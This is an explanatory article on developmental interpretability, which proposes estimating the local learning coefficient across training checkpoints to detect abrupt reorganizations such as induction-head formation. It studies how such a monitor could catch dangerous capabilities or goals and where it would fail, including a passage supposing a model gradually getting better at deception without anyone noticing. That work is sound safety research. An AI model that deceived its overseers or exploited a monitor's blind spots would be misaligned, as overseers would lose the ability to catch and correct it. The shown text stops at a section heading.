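# Detecting phase transitions in training as an early signal of new capabilities or goals

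## What is the proposal, and what would count as an early signal?

A neural network can reorganize abruptly during training while the metrics developers usually track barely change. Some researchers therefore propose measuring the geometry of the network's loss landscape at many points during training to detect these reorganizations, and checking the model for new abilities or goals as soon as one is detected. They call this approach developmental interpretability. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the landscape's geometry near the network's current parameters.

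### Training, in brief

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which number in the thousands in toy models and in the many billions in commercial ones. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 nats on that token.

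Developers lower the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step uses a small batch of text to compute which way to change every parameter so that the loss on that batch falls, then changes the parameters slightly in that direction. Researchers picture the loss as a surface over all possible parameter settings, called the loss landscape, and a training run as a path across it that leads mostly downhill. Developers save copies of the parameters during the run, called checkpoints. Researchers can measure anything on a checkpoint that they can measure on a finished model, so they can plot how a measurement changes over training. Pretraining is the long first run on a large, general body of text. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows on chosen data, for instance to make the model answer questions or decline harmful requests.

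Most current language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers, each with several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head assigns weights to earlier positions and copies information from those with high weights to the current position. Heads specialize, and researchers can remove a single head and see what the model then gets wrong.

### Induction heads

The induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, has become the standard example of abrupt reorganization. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer has copied the identity of each token to the position after it, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability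 of "sat" as the next token. Together, the two heads complete the pattern A B … A with B for any A and B, even in sequences of random tokens, so the mechanism cannot be a table of memorized phrases. It needs two layers, one for each head.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. They studied in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, and measured it as the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump, the only stretch of training where it was not convex. One-layer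 models, which cannot build induction heads, showed none of these changes.

After the window, a model tested on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* is much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it recurs. It is worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before and the model now gives too much probability to a repeat.

Co-occurrence alone would not show whether one change caused the other, so Olsson and colleagues also ran interventions. They altered the architecture so that an induction head needed only one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed the induction heads from trained small models, which eliminated almost all in-context learning in those with only attention layers. The evidence for large models is weaker, because they removed no heads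 from them and had only 15 checkpoints per model. A common cause might also explain all the changes in the window. For example, the model may first learn to make layers work together at that point, which would make induction heads and much else possible. The timing, which is what a monitor mainly depends on, is therefore well supported, but the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning in large models is still a hypothesis.

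The bump makes this transition unusually visible. Because the loss averages over a vast number of tokens, learning an ability such as arithmetic would barely change the curve. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an October 2023 post by proponents of the approach, uses the word "hidden" for sudden internal changes that the loss and the other usual metrics do not readily show. The proposal aims to detect these hidden transitions.

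### Three senses of "phase transition"

Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change and tentatively compare it to melting ice. The term has three senses in this literature, and what we can conclude from a measurement depends on which one is meant.

In thermodynamics, a phase transition occurs in a system of very many parts at equilibrium. Each possible state of the system has a free energy, which weighs the state's energy against the number of microscopic arrangements that realize it, and the system settles into the state with the lowest free energy. When ice warms past 0°C, that state changes from solid to liquid. The temperature rises smoothly, but the change happens at a single point, where derivatives of the free energy are discontinuous.

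The Bayesian sense carries this reasoning over to statistics. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings, the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded and that is general enough to cover neural networks, assigns each region of parameter space a free energy of approximately

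F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points, L the lowest loss in the region and λ the LLC there. The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. With few data, a region with a small λ can win in spite of a higher loss. But n grows faster than log n, so at some critical n a region with lower loss and larger λ overtakes it, and the posterior jumps.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) checked this in a very small network that compresses six features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. The weights form a pentagon in one solution, with a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon in another, with a loss of 0.048. The hexagon constrains three more parameters. The theory gives exact values of λ for these polygons, and sampling confirmed that the posterior jumps from one polygon to another as the amount of data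 grows.

Neither definition fits a training run directly, because SGD moves a single parameter setting along a path, so there is no distribution that could jump. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the post that launched the proposal, that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. People observe phase transitions in training in a looser sense, meaning comparatively rapid, qualitative changes in a model's internal structure or behaviour.

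Proponents are betting that transitions in the loose sense usually coincide with Bayesian ones, since the same landscape shapes both SGD and Bayesian learning. In the toy network, SGD visited the same polygons, and the loss fell in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each such drop in loss. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who co-wrote both works, said in episode *31* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification. He added that it was still unclear whether the picture is relevant to very large models.

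A rapid change may also have no Bayesian transition behind it. When Timaeus, the group that grew out of the 2023 post, announced its founding, a commenter objected that S-shaped loss curves can arise with no change in the minima of any kind of energy, because a mechanism has several components that develop together. An induction head may well be such a case, since it is of little use without its partner in the earlier layer. The commenter wanted people to say which notion of transition they meant. A researcher who co-wrote the toy-network paper replied that, as far as he knew, the loose sense has no agreed formal definition. He added that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy scale, though he was reasonably confident that they exist. Later work uses the word more cautiously. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland,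 Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides training into "developmental stages" and treats the Bayesian theory as an analogy that motivates the division.

The loose sense is the relevant one for a developer, because she wants to catch the change in her model. The Bayesian theory matters to her because it gives her a reason to expect one particular measurement to detect the change.

### From a forum post to a research group

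The idea of studying models while they develop is older than the proposal. The founding post credits Naomi Saphra, who had urged her colleagues to run any analysis of a finished model on several intermediate checkpoints too. Murfet contributed the mathematics. He had been studying singular learning theory for its own sake when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a founder of Timaeus, wrote to ask what it had to do with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

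Hoogland and colleagues published their post on the forum LessWrong on 12 July 2023, after a first conference that brought the two communities together. They gave two motivating examples, induction heads and the toy network, and planned six months of sanity checks before developing any new tools. Timaeus launched on 22 October 2023, with Jesse Hoogland as executive director and a grant of $142,000. In its first progress update, in February 2024, Timaeus reviewed the main uncertainties at the start of the work, including whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. In November 2024, in AXRP's episode *38.2* (2024), Hoogland described the group as focused on applications and on scaling its tools to frontier models as quickly as possible. The field remains small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and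 developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people.

The October 2023 post on model complexity attributes most of the risk to sudden, unwanted changes in a model's capabilities or values. When a reader asked why dangerous capabilities should arrive that way, the proponents replied that they did not expect all of them to. They considered the ones that do more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, so these seemed the most important place to start. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the founding post, thought it undersold the case for the agenda. He argued that an outside observer can extrapolate a model's behaviour between transitions, when change is slow, but not across a transition.

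This is a sensible order of priorities, but it leaves two things open. One is how much of what matters forms abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that enough does for transitions to be a useful way to organize the study of a network, and they list ways this could be false. Induction heads might be an exception, with almost everything else forming gradually. Transitions might also be so frequent that nobody could triage them, or each might involve most of the model, so that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Timaeus said the strongest critique it knew of was the uncertainty about how common transitions are. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, admired the agenda but doubted that transitions should be its central object. She would have focused it on how networks generalize.

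The other open question is whether gradual change is as safe as Wentworth's version implies. Extrapolation works for a behaviour that somebody is measuring, but if nobody tests for deception, a model could gradually get better at it unnoticed. A detector of abrupt change would not help there either.

### Four things a monitor might do

The founding post's modest aim is to detect when structure changes, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and place it among the model's other structures, so that evaluators know when and where to look. The ambitious hope is that developers could prevent a dangerous capability or a misaligned value from forming, or abort the run. A monitor would have to do quite different things to meet each aim, and induction heads are a good case for telling the two apart.

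Detection is the least demanding standard for an early signal. The monitored quantity only has to move when the model changes. For the transformers studied by Olsson and colleagues, that means an alarm around the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The natural way to score a detector is by its recall, the share of real transitions it flags, and its number of false alarms. Both scores require a list of real transitions from another source.

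Warning also requires a signal *before* the ability appears in behaviour. The lead time is the number of training steps between the two. Here the signal would have to come before the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token began to widen. Mikhail Samin, commenting on the founding post, asked whether its authors expected to find the conditions for a transition before the transition happened. Murfet replied that loss is a lagging indicator, and that he did not know whether their own measures would detect a structure as it starts to form.

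A signal with no lead time can still be early in a weaker sense, by coming early in training. In the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the whole window lies in the first one or two per cent of training, so an alarm that coincided with it would reach developers with nearly all of the run still ahead. But an ordinary test of in-context learning on the same checkpoints would detect the change just as soon, so a geometric measure with no lead time has an advantage only for abilities that nobody thought to test.

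Identification means that developers can tell what changed. When a single number for a whole network jumps, they may still have millions or billions of parameters to search. In the induction case, they would need to trace the jump to a few particular attention heads, then connect those heads to the copying of repeated text.

The last test is significance, meaning whether the change matters for safety. Induction heads are about as well understood as any structure in a transformer, and no developer would stop a run because they had formed. But Olsson and colleagues see a safety concern in the in-context learning that comes with them, because it makes a model's behavior after a long input harder to anticipate. So even when the mechanism is understood, someone still has to judge how much the change should worry a developer.

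## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly the set of low-loss parameter settings around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Sumio Watanabe's theory defined a learning coefficient for a model's whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) narrowed it to the neighbourhood of a single solution, so that each trained network has its own λ, and proposed a method for estimating it.

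### Counting the good settings

Suppose training has brought a network to a local minimum, a parameter setting w* from which no small change lowers the loss. Draw a ball around w* and choose a tolerance ε. Some settings in the ball have a loss within ε of the minimum, and together they fill a volume V(ε). As ε goes to zero, the volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ the LLC and m a whole number, the multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithmic factor drops out and λ alone sets the rate. The loss in this definition is the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce, which a developer can only approximate with a finite sample.

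If a model has a single parameter w and its loss is w², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the interval for w⁴ shrinks only about 3.2-fold, from 0.63 to 0.2. The w⁴ landscape is more degenerate, and its λ is lower, because w can vary more with almost no increase in loss.

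The contributions of independent parameters add up, so a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ has a λ of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The largest possible λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters, and it occurs when the loss is quadratic in every direction. Neural networks often have a λ strictly below d/2, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians. For example, Lau and colleagues trained a network of about 1.9 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits and estimated its λ at around 1,000, compared with about 930,000 for a fully quadratic minimum.

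The logarithmic factor matters when valleys cross. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, which meet at the origin. There λ is 1/2 and m is 2, so the volume shrinks slightly more slowly than √ε.

One can also read λ as an amount of information. Specifying a setting within tolerance ε takes a certain number of bits, and halving an already small ε takes about λ more. Researchers therefore call a solution with a low λ simple, but only in this narrow sense. In reply to Joar Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends two functions, an easy one such as the identity and a random lookup table. Because of the way the parameter enters the formula, the lookup table has a λ of 1/16 and the identity a λ of 1/2. By this measure the lookup table is the simpler solution *for that model*, although any ordinary description of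 it would be much longer. Lau and colleagues think the two notions of simplicity may agree more closely in real neural networks, but they leave this question for later work.

λ also depends on the data. The same parameters can have a different λ on English prose than on computer code, because moving them in a given direction may change the loss on one but not on the other.

### What second derivatives miss

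Before the LLC, researchers usually described the loss landscape near a solution with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its rank counts the directions in which the loss curves quadratically, and its trace adds up the curvature in those directions.

If the loss is either quadratic or completely flat in each direction, half the Hessian's rank equals λ. But the second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, the same as for a parameter with no effect, so the Hessian's rank and trace are zero in both cases, while λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for the parameter with no effect. The trace also depends on the scale of the curvature, which doesn't affect λ. A loss of 100w² has a hundred times the trace of w², and its interval of good settings is ten times narrower, but both intervals shrink at the same rate as the loss threshold is lowered, so λ is 1/2 for both. Hoogland and colleagues therefore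 advise against picturing a low λ as a wide basin.

Another weakness of curvature as a measure of a network is that it can change when the network's outputs do not. In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a constant and divide those of the next layer by the same constant without changing any output. This rescaling changes the Hessian, but Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. When they rescaled small networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, the *estimated* λ did not change either. However, they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, which nobody could do for a network whose symmetries are less obvious.

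Because λ is a single number, models with different structures can have the same value. In a model with three parameters, a loss of w₁² + w₂² leaves one parameter unused, while w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ uses all three, and λ is 1 for both. The same thing happens in the toy network with the pentagon and hexagon solutions. Chen and colleagues calculate that λ rises from 7 for the pentagon to 8.5 for the hexagon, or 1/2 for each extra parameter that the hexagon fixes. But a variant of the pentagon also has a λ of 8.5, with a loss of 0.062 against the hexagon's 0.048. A network that moved from the variant to the hexagon would reorganize and its loss would fall, but λ would not change.

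### From volume to a transition

The volume law leads to the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n, which gives the LLC its role in the theory of transitions. Here L is the minimum loss in a region of parameter space, and F is the negative logarithm of the total weight a Bayesian learner gives that region. After seeing n examples, the learner gives each parameter setting a weight proportional to e^(−n × loss). (The learner's prior beliefs also enter, but they matter little once n is large.) Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the total, so the total is roughly e^(−nL) multiplied by the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of L. By the volume law, that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n, leaving out a constant and a term in log log n.

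Consider two solutions. A simple one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and an accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 40. Their free energies at different amounts of data are:

| Examples seen (n) | Simple solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 366 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,268 |
| 31,000 | 3,203 | 3,204 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,461 |

The accurate solution's advantage in loss, 0.01n, equals its complexity penalty, 30 log n, at about 31,000 examples.

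The switch is abrupt because the odds between the solutions depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. About 550 examples before the balance point, the odds are roughly 150 to 1 in favour of the simple solution. About 550 examples after it, they are 150 to 1 against. This reversal is a Bayesian phase transition, and it happens while the data grows by less than four per cent and the landscape stays the same. If two solutions have the same loss, there is no balance point and the learner favours the one with the lower λ at every n. *Patterning* (2026) relies on this case when it treats the LLC as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner prefers.

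### The estimator, step by step

One could rearrange the formula to get λ = (F − nL)/log n, but computing F exactly would mean summing over every setting in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues avoid this with a result that Watanabe published in 2013. Flatten the learner's distribution by multiplying the loss in the exponent by a factor β, the inverse temperature, and set β to 1/log n. The average of nL over this flattened distribution then matches F in its leading terms. This gives the estimator

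λ̂ = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*)

where the hat on λ marks an estimate. The one-parameter examples show why it works. For a loss of w², the flattened distribution is a bell curve in which the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴ the average loss is 1/(4nβ), and the result is 1/4.

In a real network, researchers estimate the average using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy sampling procedure that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011.

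1. Take a checkpoint w* and compute its loss on a sample of data, the probe set.
2. Run SGLD on a copy of the checkpoint. At each step, draw a small batch from the probe set, move the parameters a little way downhill on the batch's loss, pull them a little way back toward w*, and add random noise to every parameter.
3. Record the batch loss at each step. Discard the early steps, in which the copy is still drifting away from w*, and average the rest.
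4. Subtract the loss of the checkpoint from this average.
5. Multiply the difference by nβ.

In symbols, each step changes the parameters w by

(η/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance η

where ∇L is the gradient of the batch loss, η the step size and γ the localization strength, which sets how hard the sampler pulls back toward the start. The noise drives the copy away from w*. If the landscape is degenerate, the copy finds plenty of places to go without a rise in loss, so the average stays close to the starting loss and λ̂ is small.

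The last step multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, which magnifies any error in that average. With a million examples and β at its theoretical value, nβ is about 72,000. An average rise of 0.01 nats then gives an estimate of about 720, and an error of 0.001 nats in the average changes the estimate by about 72.

### Settings, and how a bad choice shows itself

Five settings govern the sampler, and each has a characteristic way of going wrong.

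The *temperature* sets the weight of the loss relative to the noise. A theorem supports Watanabe's choice of inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, but when n is large the gradient term becomes so strong that the sampler needs tiny steps, long chains and large batches to stay stable. Hoogland and colleagues therefore sample at a higher temperature, replacing nβ = n/log n with the batch size divided by its logarithm. For a million examples and batches of a thousand, this lowers nβ from about 72,000 to about 145. The sampler responds to differences in loss of roughly 1/(nβ), so a higher temperature makes it explore a wider region and measure a coarser geometry than in the definition, where ε goes to zero.

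The *localization strength* keeps the sampler near the checkpoint. The neighbourhood must be large enough to capture the volume around the minimum (*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, 2025) but small enough to leave out other minima nearby. Its size matters even in principle, because the learning coefficient of a neighbourhood is the smallest local learning coefficient inside it (*Almost Bayesian*, 2025), so a more degenerate solution in the neighbourhood would determine the result.

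Pulling too hard also distorts the estimate, as the one-parameter case shows. Hoogland and colleagues used a γ of 100 and an nβ of about 22 for their two-layer language model. With those settings, a direction whose loss is exactly w² would contribute about 0.15 to the estimate, and one whose loss is 100w² would contribute about 0.49, although λ is 0.5 for both by definition. A strong pull therefore makes the estimate depend on curvature, when the main attraction of λ is that it does not. The size of this effect in a real network depends on how steep the loss is in each direction.

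Lau and colleagues found the *step size* the most important setting for accuracy. A larger model usually needs a smaller one. In their tests it fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about 1,000 parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those of 10 million and more, and the number of steps had to rise to compensate. They recommend a diagnostic borrowed from an older sampling method that accepts or rejects each step according to its numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but one can still compute the probability with which the older method would have accepted it, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the figure is lower, the errors are too big and the step should shrink. (Their guide says to increase it, which contradicts their own explanation and looks like a slip.)

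The last two settings are the number of *draws* (steps in one run of the sampler) and the number of *chains* (independent runs from the same checkpoint). Both vary widely in practice. For linear networks of a million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of only 200 steps, which was possible because sampling at a higher temperature allowed a step size about 20,000 times larger.

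The main tool for spotting problems is the trace, a plot of the loss or the running estimate against sampling steps. A healthy trace rises as the copy leaves the minimum, then levels off.

| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | Little visible sign; the estimate describes a wider region | Slow, noisy chains, because the gradient swamps the added noise |
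| Localization strength γ | The trace drops as the copy escapes to a better solution; the estimate may turn negative | The estimate barely responds to the landscape |
| Step size η | The trace is still climbing at the end; the estimate is too low | Spikes, values far above d/2, or numerical overflow |
| Draws per chain | The trace is still climbing at the end; the estimate is too low | None, apart from the extra computing time |
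| Chains | Repeated estimates scatter widely | None, apart from the extra computing time |

According to Lau and colleagues, the estimate can be far too low even when the trace slopes upward only slowly, so a trace that looks nearly flat is not good enough.

Researchers have to keep the settings fixed to compare checkpoints, but settings that suit one checkpoint can fail at another. Hoogland and colleagues searched for good values on the final checkpoints, then tried them on some earlier ones, where the geometry can be more complicated and the chains less stable. A developer who wants an alarm during a run has no final checkpoint to calibrate on. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve of estimates over training without changing its overall shape. This makes real changes easier to see, but any error caused by that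 particular sequence will affect every point on the curve.

### Tests against known values

To test the estimator, researchers need networks whose true λ is known, and there are very few. Calculating λ exactly requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most models. Recent theory is still far from handling ordinary networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes, but only for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ but not its exact value.

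The useful exception is the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is degenerate because many different sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on random linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters, with 54 networks in the largest class and between 93 and 100 in each of the others. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, even when SGD had to find the minimum first, which is closer to practical use. But the comparison was flawed because Aoyagi's formula, which supplied the theoretical values, gives the smallest λ among all of a network's optimal parameter settings. The test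 started from a random optimal setting, whose own λ could be larger, so the estimates were accurate relative to a lower bound on the true value.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this flaw by using a later mathematical result to generate optimal settings whose individual λ they could compute exactly. Some were the most degenerate settings possible, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. The rest were arbitrary optimal settings, in networks of up to only about 10,000 parameters because the exact calculation is harder for such settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland then compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter.

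Every sampler gave estimates that were right on average at some step size, but a considerable share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive variants stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and were better at ranking networks by λ, which is what a curve over training mainly requires. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate settings and was accurate at the arbitrary ones, where the adaptive variants overestimated it. Because the error changes with degeneracy, part of a jump in a λ curve used for monitoring could come from the sampler.

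The samplers also fail differently. When Hitchcock and Hoogland set the step size too high for RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant of SGLD, it produced absurdly large values or overflowed. On an attention head in a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no obvious warning sign. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp variant partly because its failures are easy to notice.

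Hitchcock and Hoogland point to a limit on how far these results carry over to ordinary networks. In a deep linear network, λ always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, that value is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, which gives a bound of 1/2, but λ is 1/4. The benchmark therefore contains crossing valleys but no cases like w⁴, where λ is below the bound, even though such cases are a large part of the argument for using λ.

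When a network's true λ is unknown, the evidence that the estimator works is indirect. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next). The choices that other researchers associate with simpler solutions gave lower estimates and higher accuracy on unseen images, even though most runs reached zero training loss. An optimizer designed to seek regions of low free energy also ended at lower estimates than ordinary SGD, as the theory predicts. These results support using the estimator to compare similar models, but they cannot show that any single value is correct.

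No theorem guarantees that the sampler converges. Existing proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the distance travelled, but the gradient of a deep linear network with two or more layers grows faster than that. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the estimator's success on these networks an open theoretical problem. The pull toward w* is a further approximation, because Watanabe's theorem assumes a neighbourhood with a hard boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their version gives the same λ under suitable conditions on γ.

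### Two gaps between the theory and its use

The definition of λ applies only at a local minimum of the population loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. If the loss can still decrease from there, one would expect the sampler to move downhill and the estimate to turn negative. In practice, Chen and colleagues obtained sensible values throughout training in their toy network, and Hoogland and colleagues did so in their transformers, provided the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough. They speculate that the estimator is measuring the λ of a different landscape, in which the checkpoint is at a resting point, but they leave the explanation to future work.

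This gap affects a monitor more than a study of finished models. During a transition, a network is moving from one kind of solution to another, so the estimate has the least theoretical support at the moments that matter most to a developer. Strengthening the pull is the practical remedy, but it also lets curvature distort the result. Estimates made before and after a transition, when the network has settled for a while, are easier to defend than those made during it.

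The other gap is that the free energy formula counts examples, whereas training proceeds in gradient steps, and no theorem converts steps into a value of n. In the worked example, the accurate solution takes over at about 31,000 examples, but this does not imply that SGD would find it at step 31,000. SGD might never reach that region, or might go straight to it without stopping at the simple solution.

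When researchers plot the estimate across SGD checkpoints, they hold n constant as a setting of the sampler. A jump in the estimate therefore shows that the geometry around the network has changed, not that the network has crossed a critical n. Developers cannot use the formula to predict the training step at which the next jump will occur.

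## What stages has it revealed in small transformers?

To test whether the LLC changes when a network reorganizes, researchers need networks whose reorganizations they can identify without it. They began with the toy network that compresses six features into two hidden units, where a change in internal structure is a change in geometric shape. They then moved on to small transformers, where they had to work out what had changed.

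### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

The toy network is trained to reproduce inputs with six features. In each input, one feature has a random strength between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The network has only 18 parameters, a pair of weights and a bias for each feature, and each pair of weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In the hexagon solution, all six features have an arrow.

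Chen and colleagues trained this network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting each run near a square, which represents only four features and has a high loss. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped abruptly. At each drop, the arrangement of the arrows changed and the estimate of λ jumped up. One route went through two kinds of square to the pentagon, then to the variant of the pentagon with a loss of 0.062.

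The last move on that route shows what a jump in λ consists of. In the plain pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored sixth feature can vary within limits without affecting the loss. In the variant, the network always outputs that feature's average value, 1/12. This fixes all three parameters and raises λ by 1.5. Moving from the plain pentagon to the hexagon, where the sixth feature has its own arrow, would raise λ by the same amount but lower the loss three times as much. The size of a jump in λ is therefore a poor guide to how much the network has learned.

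Chen and colleagues also started 400 runs from a wide range of parameter settings. These runs stalled at the losses of the known solutions, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimates of λ. For the most degenerate solutions the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true λ, but the order of the estimates was still correct.

A developer couldn't expect staircases this clean, because Chen and colleagues started training near squares to make transitions easy to observe. The match with the Bayesian theory is also imperfect. The theory puts the posterior's jump from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling found it between 600 and 700, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD make that jump. They suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. Their analysis also suggests that all the transitions that did occur in training have Bayesian counterparts,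 except perhaps two between high-loss squares, where it was inconclusive.

### How to divide a run into stages

Transformers have no polygons to look at, so *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from the LLC curve instead. It used the curve alone to divide training into stages, then searched for changes in the model that coincided with each stage. It is the most detailed study of this kind, and it covers two models.

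One is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. It lacks the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers have after each attention layer. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of general text. They chose this architecture because Olsson and colleagues had already described how induction heads form in it.

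The other is a transformer of about 52,000 parameters that solves regression problems. Each training sequence has its own hidden rule of four random numbers and contains up to eight inputs, each a list of four numbers. The answer to an input is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the rule, plus some noise. The model has to predict each answer from the input and the earlier examples, so it can only do well by working out the rule. This model does have feed-forward layers, and it trained for 500,000 steps.

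The division into stages has four steps.

1. Estimate λ at many checkpoints. For the language model, most of the analysis used a checkpoint every 100 steps. The regression model had 190 checkpoints in all, packed more densely early in training.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a curve through noisy points.
3. Calculate the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step.
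4. Mark a stage boundary wherever the curve is level. This happens at a peak, at a trough, or where the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction.

The logarithm corrects for λ, like the loss, changing more slowly as training goes on. On this scale, steps 500 to 1,000 count as much as steps 25,000 to 50,000. If the curve flattens but its slope never reaches zero, Hoogland and colleagues accept a boundary where the slope is smallest, as long as it is below a tolerance they set.

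The analogy with Bayesian learning gives a reason to divide training at the points where λ levels off. If a network, like a Bayesian learner, settles near one solution before moving to the next, a plateau in λ might mark a time when it has settled. A stage is the period of change between two plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual than the jumps in the toy network.

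They acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic scale and the tolerance. Once these are chosen, the procedure needs no further human judgment, but different choices could add or remove a boundary.

### The ten stages

The procedure found five stages in each model. The loss is in nats for the language model and in squared error for the regression model, so the two models' losses are not comparable.

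| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
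| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to infer the rule from the context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; weights in the final layer normalization collapse |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
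| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

### The language model

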